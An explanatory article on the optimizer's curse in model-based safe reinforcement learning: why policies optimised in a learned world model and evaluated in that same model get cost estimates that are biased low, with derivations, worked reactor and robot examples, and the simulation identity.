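# The optimizer's curse when a policy is evaluated in the learned model it was trained in

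## What does it mean to evaluate a policy in the model it was trained in?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by trial and error. Much of that trial and error now takes place in a learned model, a simulator that engineers fit to recorded data and use in place of the real system. They often then run the finished policy in the same simulator to estimate how well and how safely it will work. The search for a good policy favours policies whose dangers the simulator underestimates, so the estimate tends to make the chosen policy look safer than it is. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse.

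### The constrained decision problem

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that chooses actions. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the policy picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, that measures progress on the task. Safety problems add a second number, the *cost*, for whatever the designer wants to limit, such as damage or entry into a forbidden region. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the two totals:

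J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  (expected reward)

C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]  (expected cost)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. The designer fixes a cost limit d and looks for the policy that

maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

This is called a constrained Markov decision process. One common way to solve it is to maximise J(π) − λC(π), raising the weight λ while the cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d. The limit d therefore affects the search only through whatever estimate of C(π) the optimiser has.

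*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose cost function penalises any step above a maximum temperature. To adapt it, suppose that overheating ends a batch and costs 1, that everything else costs 0, and that there is no discounting. C(π) is then the probability that a batch overheats, and d = 0.10 allows one overheated batch in ten. This limit applies to the average over many batches, so any given batch may still overheat. A designer who can tolerate no violations needs a constraint on every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues treat as a separate and stricter type.

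The total reward and the total cost C(π) both refer to the real environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. In the offline setting, as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner has only a fixed set of trajectories produced by some earlier policy, so nobody has observed C(π) for a new policy.

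### From logged data to an estimated cost

A learned model supplies the missing responses. Engineers train the model, today usually a neural network, on logged transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the resulting reward and cost, and the next state. They adjust its parameters until it predicts the outcome of each logged state and action as closely as possible. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) uses "world model" to mean a learned or partly learned predictor of how the task-relevant parts of an environment evolve, given the history so far and, optionally, a candidate series of actions. The predicted state may be a video frame, a set of object positions or a compact internal code.

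The optimiser can then improve the policy without the real environment. The training program puts the model in a starting state and the policy picks an action. The model predicts the next state, reward and cost, and the policy acts again from the predicted state. A chain of such steps is a *rollout*. After many rollouts, the optimiser changes the policy to make chains with high reward and acceptable cost more likely, then repeats the process. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which interleaved real and imagined transitions. In the recent systems the paper studies, policy updates use only imagined rollouts. SafeDreamer, which Wang and colleagues' survey covers, includes the safety cost in this loop by weighting it against reward as described above. The *training model* is the learned model in which the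 policy was optimised.

To evaluate the finished policy, engineers freeze it and run the same loop again. They generate N fresh rollouts, add up the predicted cost in each, and take the average:

Ĉ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (total discounted cost predicted in rollout i)

The hat marks a quantity from a learned model, so Ĉ(π) is the *in-model cost* and C(π) is the *true cost*. Suppose that under some policy 4% of simulated batches overheat, while 12% would in the real reactor. Ten thousand rollouts give an average of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.002. A million rollouts would cut the standard error to about 0.0002, but the average would still be 0.04. More simulation reduces the sampling error but not the difference between the model and the reactor.

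People accept that risk because the alternatives are poor. Real-robot testing gives the most trustworthy assessment, according to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), but it is expensive, slow and hard to extend to many conditions. Testing for safety is harder still, because a test that reveals dangerous behaviour has to let it happen. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the examples of a robot that might put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, and calls hardware evaluation of safety "often simply infeasible".

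Analysts of pricing or medical treatment face a related problem, because their records contain no outcomes for decisions that nobody made. They can sometimes reweight the recorded outcomes to match a new policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that reweighting requires knowing or estimating the probabilities of the old decisions, and that it becomes very noisy when there are many possible actions. In those cases, analysts usually use a model to predict the unobserved outcomes.

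### Three questions about one policy

A number such as Ĉ(π) = 0.04 can enter an argument about whether the policy is good, whether its estimated cost is right, or whether the model ranks policies in the correct order. These come apart easily. Take four hypothetical reactor policies and a cost limit of 0.10:

| Policy | True cost C | In-model cost Ĉ | Within the limit in the model? | Within the limit in reality? |
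|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 0.30 | 0.22 | no | no |
| A | 0.12 | 0.04 | yes | no |
| B | 0.15 | 0.07 | yes | no |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | no | no |

All three new policies are much safer than the existing controller, so the optimisation helped. The model also ranks all four correctly. But every estimate is 0.08 too low, and an engineer who trusted the model would install A or B believing that it met the cost limit, when neither does. This error matters because the limit is a fixed number. It would not affect the choice if the engineer only had to pick the safest of the four.

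Real evaluations can also rank policies well while getting their values wrong. The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, once on hardware and once in a simulator built on Google's video model Veo. The simulator ranked the eight accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were lower throughout. The policies had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, so nothing had selected them for doing well in the simulator. The result is therefore weak evidence about policies optimised inside the model, because an optimiser can push a policy into situations that none of these eight ever reached.

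Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, assign a separate measure to each question. For a policy π̂ that an optimiser produced inside the model, they define

Lift = J(π̂) − J(π_base)

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

where π_base is a baseline policy and Ĵ is expected reward inside the model. Lift measures real improvement. XGap, the "exploitability gap", measures how far the model overstates the reward of the policy optimised in it. For ranking they use, among other measures, the share of policy pairs that the model puts in the same order as reality. They then went through roughly forty recent works that use world models to train or evaluate policies or to supply training data. Final task success was among the most common measures and about a dozen works checked rankings, but essentially none reported the exploitability gap. The count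 rests on the metrics in their survey tables and not on a full audit of every appendix, though a few missed cases would hardly change the picture. The accuracy of the estimate for an optimised policy is the question that bears most directly on a cost limit, and it is the one that researchers in this field have measured least.

### The optimizer's curse and the direction of the error

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with some error in each estimate, and picks the option that looks best. On average, that option turns out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a decision analysis paper that attributes the disappointment to selection rather than to bias in the estimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists their term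 alongside two other names for the effect, "winner's curse" and "post-decision surprise".

The options here are policies, and an optimiser compares a very large number of them. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes how a policy trained in a learned simulator may learn to exploit artefacts of the model and never acquire a skill that transfers to the robot. This is usually called *model exploitation*. The term covers errors that more data would remove as well as errors built into the form of the model, so it is broader than the case of unbiased estimates that Smith and Winkler analysed.

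The direction of the error needs care, because most of this literature deals with rewards. An optimistic estimate of a reward is too high, whereas an optimistic estimate of a cost is too low. For a chosen policy π̂, the *optimistic bias* in cost is

E[ C(π̂) − Ĉ(π̂) ],

where the average runs over the datasets that might have been collected, each of which would have led to its own model and its own chosen policy. A positive value means that the true cost exceeds the estimate on average. The subtraction runs the opposite way from the one in XGap, so that a positive number signals optimism in both.

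### One model in both roles

Much current work uses a single learned model for both training and evaluation. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a video model of robot manipulation, froze it, and used it both to estimate policies' success rates and to improve policies by reinforcement learning. A separately trained reward model scored each generated video, and the estimated success rate was the share of rollouts whose score passed a threshold. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes the same two uses for a model that predicts touch as well as vision. Neither project relied on imagined results alone. Liu and colleagues ran their optimised policies on a physical robot, with 50 trials for each of four tasks, and found an average gain of 20 percentage points in success over the initial policy. Because they measured this gain on the robot, it holds however accurate the model's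 own success estimates were.

Researchers in other fields check less often. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported the resulting improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 evaluated the new policy with a predictive model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the policy. Most of these models were simple statistical models of demand or treatment response, not step-by-step simulators, and the sample comes from one journal. Still, the survey shows that quantitative researchers commonly reused the training model well before robot world models became common.

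Wang and colleagues conclude from the robotics literature that one learned model can now be used both to update a policy and to audit the result. But they argue that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify that policy, because "the policy is optimized against the same errors the audit must detect".

In the reactor example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that a very fast warm-up stays below the maximum temperature. A fast warm-up finishes batches sooner, which increases the reward, and it carries no penalty in the model, so optimisation favours it. An engineer then audits the policy with ten thousand new rollouts in the same model. Every rollout includes the fast warm-up and repeats the false prediction, so the policy appears safe. The audit could have caught a programming mistake, or a policy that had looked good only because of a few lucky rollouts, but it could not catch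 the model's error about the temperature.

Wang and colleagues argue this but do not measure it. An in-model cost can still be correct if the model is accurate wherever the policy goes. But a low Ĉ(π) from the training model could mean either that the policy is safe or that the model is mistaken, and telling which requires evidence from another source.

Trials in the real environment are one such source. Another is an *evaluation model*, a second learned model not used to optimise the policy. It may predict the overheating that the training model missed, or it may repeat the mistake if it was trained on the same records or rests on the same assumptions. Fitting the two models to separate parts of the data is the obvious first step towards independence, but Bastani and colleagues found this in only four of the 53 papers they reviewed.

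## Why does choosing a policy by its estimated cost make the estimate too low?

When an engineer uses estimated costs to choose a policy and then quotes the chosen policy's estimate, that estimate is biased low even if the estimate for each policy, taken alone, is unbiased. The estimate for a policy fixed in advance is *unbiased* if E[Ĉ(π)] = C(π), meaning that the in-model costs would average to the true cost if the engineer fitted a separate model to each of many independent datasets. The estimate from any one dataset is still somewhat too high or too low. This section assumes unbiased estimates throughout, although Bastani and colleagues show that errors that do not average to zero can cause the same optimism.

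### Equal policies with noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler begin with three options that all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated cost tends to make its estimate too low, just as choosing the highest estimated reward tends to make that estimate too high. Suppose three reactor policies each overheat 12 batches in every hundred, and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 batch per hundred. The lowest of the three estimates averages 11.15, although the chosen policy's true rate is 12.

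The lowest estimate can exceed 12 only if all three errors are positive, which happens one time in eight. With ten policies it happens about one time in a thousand. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the full distribution. If F(x) is the probability that a single estimate falls at or below x, then for K independent estimates

P(lowest estimate > x) = [1 − F(x)]ᴷ.

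Each additional policy multiplies the right-hand side by another factor below 1, which pushes the lowest estimate down. If m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables, their expected minimum is −m_K, because the normal distribution is symmetric. The lowest estimate among K equally good policies therefore has an optimistic bias of σm_K, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors.

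| Number of equal policies K | Expected error of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 10 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 |

Smith and Winkler give the values up to ten, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists them up to 200. The value for 1,000 comes from numerically evaluating the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

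When the errors are normally distributed, the bias grows slowly with the number of policies K, because very large errors are extremely rare. It stays below σ√(2 ln K), which is about 5.3 standard deviations for a million policies. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) gives a bound that also holds for other distributions. When all K estimates have the same variance, that bound is σ√(K − 1), or almost 10 standard deviations for 100 policies.

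A model that is nearly right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places can produce an underestimate much closer to that bound than a model with normally distributed errors. Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of an estimate that is 9.95 too low, and otherwise has an estimate that is 0.1 too high. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, as before. Among 100 independent policies, at least one has the large error with probability 0.63, and the lowest estimate is too low by 6.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for normal errors. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on more than the standard deviation of the errors.

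### Shared errors and real differences

Estimates from one learned model are rarely independent. If the model underestimates how much heat the reactor produces, it underestimates the cost of every policy that runs the reactor hot. Smith and Winkler show the effect of such shared errors with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. When the estimates are costs and the errors are independent, the lower estimate is too low with probability 75% and too high with probability 25%. If the two errors are always the same, these probabilities are 50% each and the average bias is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too low, and the engineer always picks it.

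For normal errors the reduction has a simple formula. Let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. As in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), each variable then splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

error of policy i = σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ),

where Z and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normals. The shared part Z moves every estimate by the same amount, so it cannot affect which one is lowest. Selection acts only on the Zᵢ, and the bias falls from σm_K to σ√(1 − ρ)·m_K. For 100 equal policies it is 2.51 standard deviations at ρ = 0, 1.77 at ρ = 0.5, and 0.79 at ρ = 0.9.

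The estimates can still have large errors when the average bias is small. At ρ = 0.9, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.95σ, and in any given model it shifts all the estimates together. This shift averages to zero over possible datasets, but the engineer has only one dataset and cannot detect the shift by comparing policies.

Real differences between options also reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Their 2006 figures were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out to them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the figures with substantially larger ones:

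| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The bias still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than in the original table. At a separation of one standard deviation, it has fallen by about a third in the corrected table, compared with about three quarters in the original. The old figures still appear in Ben-Haim's notes, which reproduce the original page.

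*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) likewise notes that the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal. This is often the case towards the end of a policy search, when the optimiser compares many slight variants of one policy whose true costs hardly differ. Those variants also visit much the same states, so their cost estimates share most of their errors. The near-ties increase the bias and the shared errors reduce it, and which effect is larger depends on the problem.

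### The general inequality

None of the examples so far proves that the bias has to point in the optimistic direction. Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, give a short proof for the case of maximising a value, and it carries over directly to costs. Let π* be a policy with the lowest true cost in the policy class, and let π̂ be the policy with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose E[Ĉ(π)] = C(π) for every fixed policy π. Then

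E[Ĉ(π̂)] ≤ min C(π) ≤ E[C(π̂)].

For the left-hand inequality, note that π̂ has the lowest estimate in every dataset, so its estimate is never above that of π*:

Ĉ(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π*).

We now average both sides over datasets. The policy π* does not depend on the data, so its estimate is unbiased and has mean C(π*), which is min C(π). The right-hand inequality holds because no policy has a true cost below this minimum, so C(π*) ≤ C(π̂) for every dataset and therefore on average.

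The left-hand inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. It means that the average of the minima can be no higher than the minimum of the averages. Suppose two policies both cost 12, and two datasets are equally likely. One dataset gives estimates of 11 for the first policy and 13 for the second, and the other gives the reverse. Each policy's estimate averages 12, so the minimum of the averages is 12. But the lower estimate is 11 in both datasets, so the average of the minima is 11. An engineer who chose a policy before seeing the data would get an estimate that is right on average, but one who chooses afterwards always picks the policy whose cost is underestimated.

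The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent across policies, and the policy class can be infinite. But the optimiser must find the lowest estimate. If the search stops early at a policy whose estimate is above that of π*, the first step of the proof fails, and the theorem no longer guarantees optimism.

The total optimistic bias is the sum of the two gaps:

E[C(π̂) − Ĉ(π̂)] = {min C(π) − E[Ĉ(π̂)]} + {E[C(π̂)] − min C(π)}.

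The first gap is how far the chosen policy's estimate lies below the best achievable cost. The second is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one. For example, suppose two policies cost 12 and 13, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The engineer picks the worse policy 24% of the time. The chosen policy costs 12.24 on average, while its estimate averages 11.80. The first gap is therefore 0.20 and the second is 0.24, for a total bias of 0.44.

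Either gap can be zero. Ito and colleagues describe a person who estimates the probability of heads from three tosses of a fair coin, then bets on the side that looks more likely, winning $1 for a correct guess. The estimated winnings average 75 cents and the true winnings average 50 cents. Heads and tails are equally good bets, so the second gap is zero and the first is the full 25 cents. The second gap is positive whenever the optimiser has some chance of choosing a policy that is not truly the best. For a finite set of options, van Hasselt proves that the first gap is zero only if every truly best option always has the best estimate.

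Van Hasselt also reports that no estimator of the best true value is unbiased in every case, even for two normal distributions, because the minimum has a kink where two policies tie and the data do not determine exactly where that kink lies. This result concerns the middle term of the chain, min C(π), but an engineer certifying one particular policy needs the right-hand term, C(π̂).

A policy normally consists of many choices, one for each situation it may meet. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains why the errors of these choices do not cancel. He considers a decision tree in which chance first selects a situation and the decision-maker then picks the option that looks better of two. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations, and in each one the two options are equally good and have independent estimates with errors of standard deviation 1. The lower cost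 estimate in each situation is too low by 0.56 on average. Averaging over all 100 situations leaves this bias unchanged but shrinks the random variation to about 0.08, so the policy's estimated cost looks precise even though it is too low.

Gelman also stresses that the curse is an error in the estimate and does not make the decision a bad one. In the example with true costs of 12 and 13, choosing the policy with the lower estimate gives an average true cost of 12.24, compared with 12.50 for tossing a coin. Choosing by the estimates therefore still helps the engineer, even though the chosen policy's estimate is too low on average.

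### The simulation optimization bias

Robotics researchers have studied a version of this bias under another name. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in physics simulators with randomised parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. They drew n sets of parameters and looked for the policy with the highest average return over the resulting n simulators. They defined the *simulation optimization bias* as the expected return of the best policy in the sample minus the best return achievable over the whole distribution of simulators. Written for costs, with Ĉₙ(π) as the average cost of π over the n simulators, it becomes

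min C(π) − E[min Ĉₙ(π)] ≥ 0.

The simulation optimization bias is only the first of the two gaps. Muratore and colleagues call the second the *optimality gap*, which compares a given policy with the best one. The full optimistic bias is the simulation optimization bias plus the expected optimality gap of the chosen policy. However, their "true" return is the average over the distribution of randomised simulators, rather than the return on the real robot. If that distribution does not include anything like the real robot, both gaps could be zero and the policy could still fail on hardware.

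In their example, a person in a catapult has landed on either Mars or Venus, does not know which, and wants to fly as low as possible. The person controls only the extension θ of the spring. To put simple numbers on it, suppose that the planets are equally likely and that the height in metres is θ² on Mars and (θ − 2)² on Venus. The true cost of a setting is its average height, (θ − 1)² + 1, which is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals 1 metre.

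An optimiser that has sampled only one planet sets θ to 0 or 2, whichever is perfect for that planet, and predicts a height of zero. The true average height for either setting is 2 metres. With n sampled planets, the optimiser sets θ to the average of the sampled optima, and working out the averages gives:

E[Ĉₙ(π̂)] = 1 − 1/n,  min C(π) = 1,  E[C(π̂)] = 1 + 1/n.

The simulation optimization bias is 1/n and the full optimistic bias is 2/n. Someone who corrected only for the first would still report a cost that is too low by 1/n.

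In this example the bias falls steadily as n grows. Muratore and colleagues prove, building on earlier work in stochastic optimisation, that the simulation optimization bias never rises in expectation when they add another independently sampled simulator. For costs their argument goes as follows. Take n + 1 simulators and leave out each one in turn. This gives n + 1 overlapping groups of n simulators. Let Ĉ₍₋ᵢ₎(π) be the average cost in the group without simulator i. Every simulator appears in the same number of groups, so the overall average is the average of the group averages:

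Ĉₙ₊₁(π) = (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ Ĉ₍₋ᵢ₎(π).

Now compare two ways of optimising. One policy has to serve all the groups at once, or each group may have its own best policy. Separate policies can only reduce the average cost, so

min Ĉₙ₊₁(π) ≥ (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ min Ĉ₍₋ᵢ₎(π).

Each group is itself a random sample of n simulators, so every term on the right has the same expected value, E[min Ĉₙ(π)]. Averaging over samples gives

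E[min Ĉₙ₊₁(π)] ≥ E[min Ĉₙ(π)].

The expected in-sample minimum therefore rises towards the best true cost, min C(π), or stays where it is. The best true cost does not depend on n, so the gap cannot grow. The argument does not give a rate, and it does not cover the second gap, because it does not involve the chosen policy's performance outside the sample. It also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. If an engineer adds simulators that all share one false assumption about friction, the estimate moves closer to the best cost under that assumption, but perhaps no closer to the best cost in reality.

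### Passing a cost limit

Safety engineers usually accept any policy whose estimated cost Ĉ(π) is within the limit d, then prefer the one with the most reward. This pass-or-fail test also selects on the estimate, so the problem remains even though nobody is minimising Ĉ(π).

Return to the reactor, and suppose 100 policies each overheat 12 batches in a hundred. The limit is 10, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Every one of these policies violates the limit. A given policy passes if its error is −2 or lower, which has a probability of about 0.023. The probability that at least one of them passes is

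1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The average estimate of a policy that passes follows from the formula for the mean of a normal distribution cut off at the limit. Write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of a standard normal, and let a = (d − C)/σ, which here is −2. Then

E[Ĉ | Ĉ ≤ d] = C − σ·φ(a)/Φ(a) = 12 − 2.37 ≈ 9.6.

So an engineer who tries 100 bad policies will probably find one whose estimated cost is slightly below the limit, even though its true cost is 12.

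Marks (2013) named the general effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. A *satisficer* accepts an option that is good enough, even if it may not be the best. According to Marks, people systematically overvalue uncertain prospects when they choose them because their estimated value exceeds a threshold. He calls this effect more general than both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, which in his usage involves competing bidders in an auction.

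This bias can arise even when there is only one policy. Suppose an engineer tests a policy and will install it only if its estimated cost is low enough. Suppose also that the estimate, averaged over all possible datasets, equals the true cost. If the policy fails the test on some datasets, the average over the datasets where it passes is below the true cost, because those are the datasets with the lower estimates. This argument does not require the errors to be normally distributed.

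The size of the effect depends on where the true cost lies. With a limit of 10 and a standard deviation of 1:

| True cost | Probability of passing | Average estimate when it passes | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 7.94 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 8.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 9.20 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 9.47 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 9.63 | 2.37 |

A policy whose true cost is well below the limit passes almost regardless of its error, so selection hardly distorts its estimate. A policy whose true cost is far above the limit passes only if a large error lowers its estimate. The bias is therefore largest for the policies that the test should have rejected. The engineer can infer little from a passing estimate just below 10 about which of these rows it came from.

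The chance that a passing policy is safe then depends on how many safe and unsafe policies were tested. Suppose five safe policies, each with a true cost of 8, are tested along with the 100 unsafe ones. On average about 4.9 safe and 2.3 unsafe policies pass, so nearly a third of those that pass violate the limit. The problem is worse if the unsafe policies also earn more reward, as they would if running hotter finished batches sooner. An engineer who takes the most rewarding policy that passes will then choose an unsafe one whenever at least one passes, which happens 90% of the time with or without the five safe policies.

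Shared errors help here only by making it less likely that any unsafe policy passes. If all 100 unsafe policies had exactly the same error, that probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.023. But when they did pass, all 100 would pass together, and their estimates would still average 9.6.

### Trading cost against reward

The common method described earlier maximises J(π) − λC(π), so how strongly it selects on the cost estimate depends on the weight λ. The general inequality applies to this combined score, so the selected policy's estimated score is too high on average. Determining how much of that excess comes from overestimated reward and how much from underestimated cost requires stronger assumptions.

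Suppose K policies all have the same true reward and the same true cost. Let policy i have a reward error Rᵢ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σr, and a cost error Eᵢ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σc. The two errors are independent of each other and of the errors of all the other policies. The weight λ is fixed in advance. The optimiser then picks the policy with the largest error in the score,

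Uᵢ = Rᵢ − λEᵢ.

The derivation takes three steps. First, Uᵢ is normal with standard deviation

s = √(σr² + λ²σc²),

so the winner's score error averages s·m_K.

Next comes the link between the score error and the cost error. Their covariance is −λσc², because a lower cost estimate raises the score. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the known variable:

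E[Eᵢ | Uᵢ = u] = −(λσc²/s²)·u.

Finally, put in the winner's average score error for u. The winner's identity depends only on the scores, so the straight line still applies, and

E[cost error of the winner] = −(λσc²/√(σr² + λ²σc²))·m_K.

Statisticians call a variable that accompanies a ranked one a *concomitant*. The last step uses a general result from David and Galambos, stated in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020). The expected concomitant is its mean plus the product of its correlation with the ranked variable, its standard deviation, and the standardised expected value of the ranked variable. Here the correlation is −λσc/s.

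If λ is zero, the optimiser ignores cost altogether and the winner's cost estimate is unbiased. As λ grows, the bias approaches −σc·m_K, the value for an optimiser that minimises estimated cost and nothing else. With 100 policies and σr = σc = 1, the winner's average cost error is:

| Weight λ | Average cost error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −1.12 |
| 1 | −1.77 |
| 3 | −2.38 |
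| very large | −2.51 |

The training program raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit, so a stricter limit tends to give a higher λ, which makes the optimiser select more strongly on errors in the cost. The cost estimate therefore tends to be least reliable where the designer asks for the most safety. The formula describes one round of selection at a given λ. It does not describe the whole training process, because the program adjusts λ in response to Ĉ(π), so λ depends on the same errors.

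For small λ, the bias is roughly −λσc²m_K/σr. Doubling σc, the noise in the cost estimate, therefore makes the bias about four times as large. Increasing σr, the noise in the reward estimate, makes the bias smaller because the chosen policy is more often one whose reward was overestimated. This doesn't improve the evaluation overall, because the chosen policy's reward is then overestimated by more.

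The assumption that reward and cost errors are independent is doubtful in a learned model. In the reactor, overheating ends a batch. A model that fails to predict overheating underestimates the cost and also overestimates the number of finished batches, so it gets both numbers wrong in the attractive direction. Let κ be the covariance between a policy's reward error and its cost error, which is negative in this case. The same three steps give

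E[cost error of the winner] = ((κ − λσc²)/√(σr² − 2λκ + λ²σc²))·m_K.

With λ = 0, this is κm_K/σr, which is no longer zero. If the correlation between the two errors is −0.5, the cost estimate of the policy selected from 100 equal policies is 1.25 standard deviations too low, even though cost played no part in the selection. A positive covariance has the opposite effect. For example, a model that overestimates how far a robot travels may overestimate both its progress and its wear. The selected policy's cost estimate would then be too high if λ is small enough.

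## How do errors in a learned model become a low cost estimate?

A learned model makes errors in its predictions of individual steps. A policy's cost estimate accumulates the errors in the steps that policy takes, so the optimiser affects the estimate's error by choosing the policy. The simulation identity is an exact formula for how these errors add up.

### The simulation identity

Imagine running a policy π in the real environment and comparing every step with the model's prediction. The model may predict the wrong cost for the step, or it may give the wrong probabilities for the next state. A wrong next state matters only if it changes the costs that follow. The identity therefore uses the *continuation cost* V̂_π(s), which is the total discounted cost that the model predicts from state s onwards under π. The one-step error is

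b_π(s, a) = c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a) + γ·( E_real[V̂_π(s′)] − E_model[V̂_π(s′)] ).

Here c and ĉ are the true and predicted costs of the step, and the two expectations average over the next state s′ in reality and in the model. A positive b_π means the model underestimates the cost.

Let ρ_π(s, a) be the *occupancy*, or how often π visits state s and takes action a in the real environment, with later steps discounted and the total scaled to 1. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, state the identity for rewards. For costs it reads

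C(π) − Ĉ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ ρ_π(s, a)·b_π(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

The proof follows the policy through the real states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The in-model cost Ĉ(π) is the average of V̂_π(s₀), which can be written as a sum whose terms cancel in pairs:

V̂_π(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ·( V̂_π(sₜ) − γV̂_π(sₜ₊₁) ).

Subtracting this from the true discounted cost gives

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ·( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γV̂_π(sₜ₊₁) − V̂_π(sₜ) ) ].

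Inside the model, V̂_π(sₜ) is the average predicted cost of the step plus γ times the average predicted continuation cost. Substituting this turns each bracket into b_π(sₜ, aₜ), on average. The factor in front is the sum of the weights γᵗ, which is 1/(1 − γ). It is called the *effective horizon*, and it is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor. At each step there is a 0.5% chance that a wheel slips out of line, and from then on the robot scrapes the wall at a cost of 1 per step. The model predicts the scraping correctly but gives the slip a probability of zero, so the cost in the model is 0. With γ = 0.99, scraping forever has a discounted cost of 100. The one-step error while the wheel is straight is therefore 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. The robot spends 66.9% of its discounted time with a straight wheel, so the true cost is 100 × 0.669 × 0.495 = 33.1.

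With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten times shorter, and the same model error produces a gap of 0.43, which is 77 times smaller. A longer horizon gives the wheel more chances to slip and leaves more time for scraping after each slip. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, reflects both effects. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a bound on the gap for every policy in terms of the model's worst one-step errors. The part of the bound from wrong transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon, while the part from wrong rewards or costs grows only in proportion to it.

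Such bounds are often far above the actual gap. Timor and colleagues tested one with separate terms for errors in the dynamics and in the reward. It held in all 525 test cases, but it was typically about 29 times too large on one benchmark and 286 times too large on the other. The identity gives the gap exactly, but calculating it requires the real transition probabilities, which the engineer does not have.

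### What the optimiser controls

The identity can be rearranged as

Ĉ(π) = C(π) − (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ ρ_π(s, a)·b_π(s, a).

An optimiser can therefore lower the in-model cost either by making the policy safer or by finding a policy that makes the last term larger. The last term can change even though the model is fixed, because both ρ_π and V̂_π depend on the policy.

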